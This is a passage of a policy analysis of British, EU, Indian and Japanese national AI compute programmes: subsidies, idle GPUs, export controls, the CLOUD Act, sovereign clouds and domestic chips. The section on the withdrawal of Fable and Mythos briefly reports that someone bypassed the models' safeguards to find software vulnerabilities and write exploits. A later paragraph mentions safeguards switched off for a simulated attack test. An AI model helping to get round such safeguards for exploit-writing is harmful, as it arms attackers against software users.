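Sakura had revenue of ¥21.8 billion in the year to March 2024. Its plan for about 10,000 GPUs required an investment of around ¥100 billion, nearly five times that revenue. Without the subsidy, a company of this size would probably not have tried this, and its banks would probably not have let it.

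Sakura's revenue rose by 44 percent in the year to March 2025, to ¥31.4 billion, and its operating profit reached ¥4.1 billion as AI developers rented the new machines. It then reported an operating loss for the quarter to June 2025 and cut its forecast for the year, because weaker demand than expected left GPU revenue below plan while depreciation and staff costs were rising.

Sakura has little room for a bad year because it has so much hardware. Even with METI paying half, Sakura's share of the plan is about ¥50 billion. Over five years, that is ¥10 billion a year in depreciation once everything is installed, more than twice its operating profit in the good year. Large AI customers may also rent hundreds of GPUs for one training project and leave when it ends, so losing a single contract can make a noticeable part of the capacity idle.

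Sakura has meanwhile tried to win steadier business from the state. Japan's Digital Agency buys cloud services for ministries and local authorities from a list of approved suppliers, all of them American (Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle) until November 2023. That month it added Sakura, on condition that the company meet all its technical requirements by the end of March 2026. The listing lets Sakura compete for long-term public contracts and gives the government a domestic alternative. But most of this work is administrative, such as tax records and benefits, and runs on ordinary servers, so it can support Sakura's finances without using much of its GPU capacity.

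### Who loses when chips stand idle

Suppose a company buys a chip for £40,000 and earns only £25,000 in rent from it before newer chips make it worthless. Ignoring running costs, the company loses £15,000 under India's original scheme. The state pays 40 percent of the rent, or £10,000, all of it for computing that somebody used. In Japan, the state pays half the purchase price, or £20,000, whether or not the chip's users are the ones it intended to support, and the company makes £5,000. India's five-year purchase would move most of the loss to the state, provided the agreed price covers the company's costs.

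| | India, original scheme | India, five-year purchase | Japan |
|---|---|---|---|
| When the state commits its money | When it approves a user | When it signs with the supplier | When it approves an investment |
| Who pays for idle hours | Supplier | State | Supplier, after the state has paid up to half the capital cost |
| Who bears early obsolescence | Supplier | Mostly the state, for five years | Both |
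| Who chooses the users | State | State | Supplier |

Because India first placed the risk on suppliers, they had a good reason to offer chips they already had. The minister told the Rajya Sabha that 14,461 of the 18,693 GPUs in the first round were already installed, so at most 4,232, or 23 percent, could have been bought after the bids. Some companies may have bought chips earlier because they expected the tender, which the government had announced months before. Inc42's *Over 17K GPUs Installed Under IndiaAI Mission* reports that E2E had made all its promised GPUs available by mid-2025, while Jio and CtrlS had yet to install theirs.

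The minister presented the installed chips as an advantage because they were "available for immediate use". That is a fair reply if the aim is cheap access. A subsidy can let people run work they could not otherwise afford without adding any GPUs, and with so many GPUs idle, subsidised users are unlikely to have displaced others. But the reply is weaker if the aim is to increase the country's capacity. Indian companies are now planning purchases far beyond the mission's scale. Yotta alone intends to order 95,000 of Nvidia's newest GPUs, according to Business Standard's *Yotta to order 50K Nvidia Vera Rubin GPUs* (2026). The mission may have helped Yotta to grow, but an order two and a half times the size of the national pool must depend mainly on other customers.

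In *Why India's AI mission is funding the wrong half*, Sahdev (2026) objects to any subsidy for compute. He argues that chips lose value within a few years and computing gets cheaper without India's help, so the money would be better spent on data in Indian languages. The government said in a February 2026 Press Information Bureau statement that limited access to compute had confined AI development to a few large institutions. Sahdev is probably right about the long-run price, but a start-up that needs eight H100s this year cannot wait for it to fall. His argument is stronger against a five-year purchase, which locks in today's price for chips as they age.

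Whether Japan's subsidies created new capacity depends on the recipient. Sakura's investment was so large for its size that it probably would not have gone ahead without the subsidy. SoftBank has annual revenue of more than ¥6 trillion and was already investing in AI data centres, so its ¥42.1 billion subsidy may have partly paid for machines it would have bought anyway. METI argues that domestic companies would otherwise build too little and too late, because GPUs are expensive and future demand is uncertain. That is plausible for Sakura, whose results in 2025 showed that the uncertainty was real. The subsidy may have led SoftBank only to invest earlier or on a larger scale, which is a much smaller gain for the same public share of the cost.

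## How far national compute reduces dependence on American suppliers

The British, EU, Indian and Japanese programmes have largely achieved control over where their compute is located and who operates it, but none controls the supply of accelerators, which come from American companies.

| Programme | Compute on home territory | Domestic operator | Domestic accelerators |
|---|---|---|---|
| Britain: AIRR | Yes | Yes, universities | No: Nvidia and AMD |
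| EU: EuroHPC | Yes | Yes, public computing centres | No: mainly Nvidia and AMD |
| India: IndiaAI panel | Yes | Mostly | No: Nvidia, AMD, Intel, Amazon and Google |
| Japan: METI subsidies | Yes | Yes, private companies | No: mainly Nvidia |

India's exceptions at the second level include the Japanese-owned Netmagic. Amazon designed its AI chips for its own data centres, so a supplier that offers them is probably reselling time on machines that Amazon runs.

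Most other countries are in a similar position. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, tracks projects that governments have backed with substantial public money for strategic reasons in its Sovereign AI Index. The August 2026 update lists 184 projects in 67 countries, according to its *Sovereign AI’s Second Wave Is Coming Into View* (2026). About 59 percent of the projects are for infrastructure, and Nvidia supplies the GPUs for 45 percent of those, according to CNAS's *The Rise of Sovereign AI*. More than three-fifths of the projects have a disclosed foreign partner, and four-fifths of those involve an American company, so American companies have a known role in about half of all the projects.

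Nvidia's 45 percent share is a minimum, since some entries don't list their chips. The share of projects with no disclosed foreign partner rose from 31 to 37 percent after April. That could reflect growing independence, or the newer projects may not have announced their suppliers yet.

### Export licences, repairs and replacements

Export controls apply when a chip is transferred, so they affect the first delivery and any later replacements, but installed chips can keep running without a new licence.

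In January 2025, in its last days, the Biden administration issued a rule that would have covered chip exports to almost every country. *Sovereign by necessity* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) describes the rule's three tiers. Eighteen close allies, including Britain, Japan and ten EU members, would have had preferential access to advanced chips. Countries under arms embargoes would have had almost none, and everyone else would have had a capped quantity. The capped group included India and the other 17 EU members, among them Poland, which EuroHPC chose two months later as the site of an AI Factory. The cap was roughly 50,000 H100-class chips per country up to 2027, with extra allowances for companies that met American security conditions. Yotta's planned order of 95,000 newer GPUs would have far exceeded the cap.

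The Trump administration repealed the rule in May 2025, before its main obligations took effect, and did not replace it. The four programmes therefore never had to work under the caps. But the 2018 law that gave the government this power is still in force, and a later administration could impose new caps during a five-year programme. Licences also give the United States bargaining power. The United Arab Emirates accepted limits on its cooperation with China as one condition of getting American chips.

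Countries also depend on their suppliers between purchases. The American company Hewlett Packard Enterprise built Isambard-AI, and the French company Eviden built JUPITER, but both machines need software updates and spare chips from Nvidia. Without them, the machines would keep working at first, but failed chips would stay out of service, security holes would stay open, and new AI software would gradually stop supporting the hardware. Britain will have to buy again before long anyway, because the grant for Isambard-AI ends in December 2029.

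### The CLOUD Act and "sovereign" clouds

Suppose a Polish ministry keeps its letters with an American hyperscaler in Warsaw. Under the CLOUD Act of 2018, an American court can order a company within its jurisdiction to hand over data that the company controls. The hyperscaler can contest the order, but it can't refuse merely because the server is in Poland. If the ministry moves to a purely Polish cloud company, the court can't order the new provider to hand over the letters. This is true even if the provider uses Nvidia chips, because Nvidia doesn't hold the letters. The act covers only the disclosure of data. To make a company suspend a service, the American government would use other powers, such as sanctions or export controls.

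American companies now sell "sovereign" clouds meant to ease concerns about depending on them. Meinhardt and colleagues compare several. Microsoft still operates its Sovereign Public Cloud, but customers can keep their encryption keys elsewhere so that Microsoft can't read their stored data. S3NS, which the French company Thales controls, runs Google's cloud technology in France, so American courts have much less power over it and it can turn down American requests for customers' files. Amazon's European Sovereign Cloud has only EU-resident staff but still belongs to Amazon, so its legal protection is weaker. Defence agencies can buy systems with no connection to the cloud provider's network. These products protect data better than an ordinary cloud account does, but customers still need updates from an American company. S3NS, for example, depends on Google for new versions of its software.

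By June 2026, OpenAI had 18 national partnerships under its OpenAI for Countries scheme, some of them involving local data centres that could run its models. Its customers can't inspect or alter those models. OpenAI can also withdraw for commercial reasons, and it has already shelved Stargate UK, its British data-centre project.

The four national programmes mostly avoid the CLOUD Act because their operators are domestic, but they provide only part of their countries' compute. In Britain, private investors have committed £28 billion to data centres in the government's AI Growth Zones, according to DSIT, while AIRR is to receive a little over £1 billion.

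*How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute* (Richardson, Yi and colleagues, 2025), the best evidence on who runs such data centres, uses public reports to study 775 existing and planned projects outside the United States. American companies operated 18 percent of the projects, but these made up 48 percent of the total value because they included many of the largest. Projects operated by companies from the host country made up only 11 percent of the value. The researchers could not identify an operator for 53 percent of the projects, which made up 36 percent of the value, so the American share of the value could be anywhere from 48 to 84 percent. They also started from a list of well-known cloud companies, which probably made AWS easier to spot than a small local operator. Their data end in the third quarter of 2024, before much of the recent boom in construction.

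### The withdrawal of Fable and Mythos

On 12 June 2026 the American Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence before any foreign person could use its Fable and Mythos models. The order applied worldwide, including to foreigners working legally in the United States. According to reports that Woodward and Rogoyski cite, someone had found a way to bypass the models' safeguards, allowing users to find unknown software vulnerabilities and write code to exploit them. Anthropic couldn't sort its users by nationality at short notice, so it switched the models off for everyone. On 26 June the department exempted some trusted partners from the licence for Mythos, the more specialised model. International access to Fable returned on 1 July with tighter safeguards.

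The case shows that foreign governments can cut off access to rented AI models, as advocates of sovereign compute argue. But the order was addressed to the company that made the models, not to any data centre. Customers who used Fable through the big cloud platforms lost it at the same time as everyone else. A country with a hundred supercomputers like Isambard-AI would have lost it too, because it would not have had the model's parameters.

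A national machine would have helped a ministry that had prepared for losing access to its American supplier. If the ministry had already downloaded an open-weight model, tested it on old letters and reserved some domestic chips, it could have moved its work to them the same day. The public might not have noticed much difference in the replies.

A cyber-security agency would have noticed the gap between an open-weight substitute and the leading American models. In July the British and American governments' AI testing bodies assessed Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, on a simulated attack on a company's network. Woodward and Rogoyski report that it completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps, compared with 28.5 for the leading American models. It finished the whole attack once in ten attempts, while the strongest closed models did so six or seven times. The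 testers had switched off the closed models' safeguards, so ordinary customers would not have got quite the same performance from them. But Kimi K3 came out a month after the withdrawal, so an agency looking for a substitute in June would have had to use a weaker model.

Britain and India could supply the hardware for such a fallback. Moonshot recommends at least 64 closely connected accelerators for Kimi K3. Isambard-AI has 85 times that number but connects them in smaller groups, which would probably slow the model down. India has thousands of idle GPUs. Britain's greater difficulty is that AIRR allocates compute to research projects lasting a few months, while a public service has to run every day. Ministers would have to reserve chips in advance or take them from researchers in an emergency.

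Governments could also lose access to open-weight models. In July there were reports that the American government was considering restrictions on Chinese ones. Woodward and Rogoyski therefore advise governments to store their own copies of the parameters, since a foreign government can close a download site but can't easily remove a copy held in another country.

### The scale of a frontier cluster

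Training a replacement for the withdrawn models would take much more hardware than running an open-weight model. Colossus 2, owned by the American company SpaceXAI, has about 550,000 accelerators.

| | Accelerators | Number needed to equal Colossus 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Isambard-AI | 5,448 | 101 |
| JUPITER | about 24,000 | 23 |
| India's whole subsidised pool | 38,231 | 14 |
| One planned EU gigafactory | about 100,000 | 5.5 |

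Even five gigafactories together would have fewer chips than Colossus 2 has now, and SpaceXAI plans to expand it to a million chips. The table also understates the gap, because Colossus 2 has newer chips than Isambard-AI or JUPITER, and India's pool is spread among roughly 15 suppliers, so nobody could use all of it for one model.

A model some way behind the frontier needs far less compute. SK Telecom of South Korea trained A.X K1, which has 519 billion parameters, on 1,024 to 1,536 Nvidia H200s in about 73 days, according to CNAS. That is at most 2.7 million GPU-hours, or less than 6 percent of what Isambard-AI could supply in a year. A group of British companies is building an open-weight national model on Isambard-AI, with release planned for late 2026.

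Such models can be useful even though they are well behind the best. The Swiss canton of Ticino adapted Apertus, a model that Switzerland trained from scratch, to translate confidential documents. CNAS reports that the adapted model does this better than one of Meta's Llama models.

### What ownership is worth

Owning a supercomputer gives a government control over a machine that is already running, but the government will still need Nvidia's agreement, and perhaps the US Commerce Department's, to buy the next one. The owner decides who uses the machine and under which country's law, and no foreign company can close its account. Governments that build their own compute cite this control as a reason for ownership, and Nvidia promises its customers much the same.

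A country that replaces American clouds with its own data centres still depends on American chips, but it has more time to respond if supply is cut off, and that time is worth paying for. CNAS objects that such a country "only shifts exposure from one layer of the U.S. tech stack to another", and its index shows convincingly that the chips and servers are mostly American. But the index doesn't measure how quickly a supplier could do harm. A cloud company can suspend a customer in an afternoon. If the United States stopped selling chips to Britain, Isambard-AI could keep running for years while the government negotiated or looked for another supplier. That is far longer than the June dispute, which lasted less than three weeks.

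Woodward and Rogoyski think a limited fallback is enough for most countries. They estimate that domestic machines to run open-weight or licensed models for government and critical infrastructure would cost tens to low hundreds of millions of dollars, and that adapting an open-weight model to a national language would cost less than $10 million. They would rely on diplomacy for access to the best models, seeking published criteria for restrictions, advance notice and exemptions for allies. Isambard-AI costs £300 million to build and run, which is more than most of their range, so a lack of money is not what stops Britain from having this kind of fallback.

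A fallback may be too weak for the job. Woodward and Rogoyski accept that a government defending its networks with last year's model could face attackers who have a newer one. A fallback also does little for economic growth, since a start-up that loses the best model for months may lose its customers to a foreign rival that still has it. The proposal suits a ministry handling letters much better than it suits cyber defence or start-ups.

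### AMD, Intel and British chips

Some governments have tried to depend less on Nvidia by buying from its competitors. Cambridge replaced Intel GPUs with AMD ones, and India's panel offers both. A second supplier is useful if Nvidia raises its prices or runs short of chips. But Meinhardt and colleagues warn that moving away from Nvidia can mean rewriting a lot of code, so users can only switch easily if they keep their programs working on both kinds of chip. Buying from AMD or Intel also gives no protection against the American government, because both are subject to the same export rules as Nvidia.

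Britain is trying to create domestic suppliers. Its AI Hardware Plan of June 2026 included £150 million for an advance market commitment, in which the government agrees to buy a product before it is on sale. In December the government awarded contracts worth £146.8 million to Fractile, OLIX and Lumai, according to the Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade's *British AI hardware pioneers backed with over £140 million in further support* (2026). AIRR will use the hardware. The government has also invested in Fractile and OLIX through the Sovereign AI Fund.

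Much of this hardware is still unproven. Fractile and OLIX are designing chips for inference, which is what a national fallback mostly needs, and Lumai's processors calculate with light. Fractile planned to send its first chip for manufacture in the second half of 2026 and reach data centres in 2027, according to its chief executive in Tech.eu's *We are sprinting towards implementation of our first chip* (2025). The Next Web's *A 25-year-old just tripled his London chip startup to $3.3bn* reports that OLIX had not shipped a chip by August 2026 and expected its first customers in 2027.

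The Cabinet Office's *Sovereign AI and British Business Bank invest in British firm* (2026) said the government's investment in Fractile would reduce "dependence on fragile overseas supply chains". That depends on where the chips are made, and Fractile is unlikely to make its chips in Britain. The company says its design suits the advanced factories that make all the leading AI chips, according to Semiconductor Digest. Most of these factories are in Taiwan, and none are in Britain. Fractile's job advertisement *Manufacturing Operations Technical Programme Manager* refers to an outside chip factory, a packaging partner and a contract manufacturer. At its new site in Bristol, Fractile will build the finished chips into larger systems and test software, according to Computing's *Fractile announces £100m expansion amid wider push for UK AI leadership*.

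OLIX has not said publicly who will make its chips. Its first design does without high-bandwidth memory and advanced packaging, which are in short supply and come mostly from Asia. That would remove two possible bottlenecks, but OLIX would still need a factory to make the chip itself. In its plan, DSIT acknowledges that a few places dominate the most advanced chip manufacturing, and promises British companies better access to overseas factories.

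If the chips work, Britain will have reached the third level of control, which is defined by the vendor's nationality. It would gain suppliers that the American government can't control as directly as Nvidia, and some of the profits would stay in Britain. But a blockade of Taiwan could stop production, and American export rules can cover chips made abroad with American software or equipment. Japan is focusing on manufacturing instead. It is subsidising Rapidus, which is building an advanced chip factory in Hokkaido but relies on technology from IBM and machines from the Dutch company ASML.
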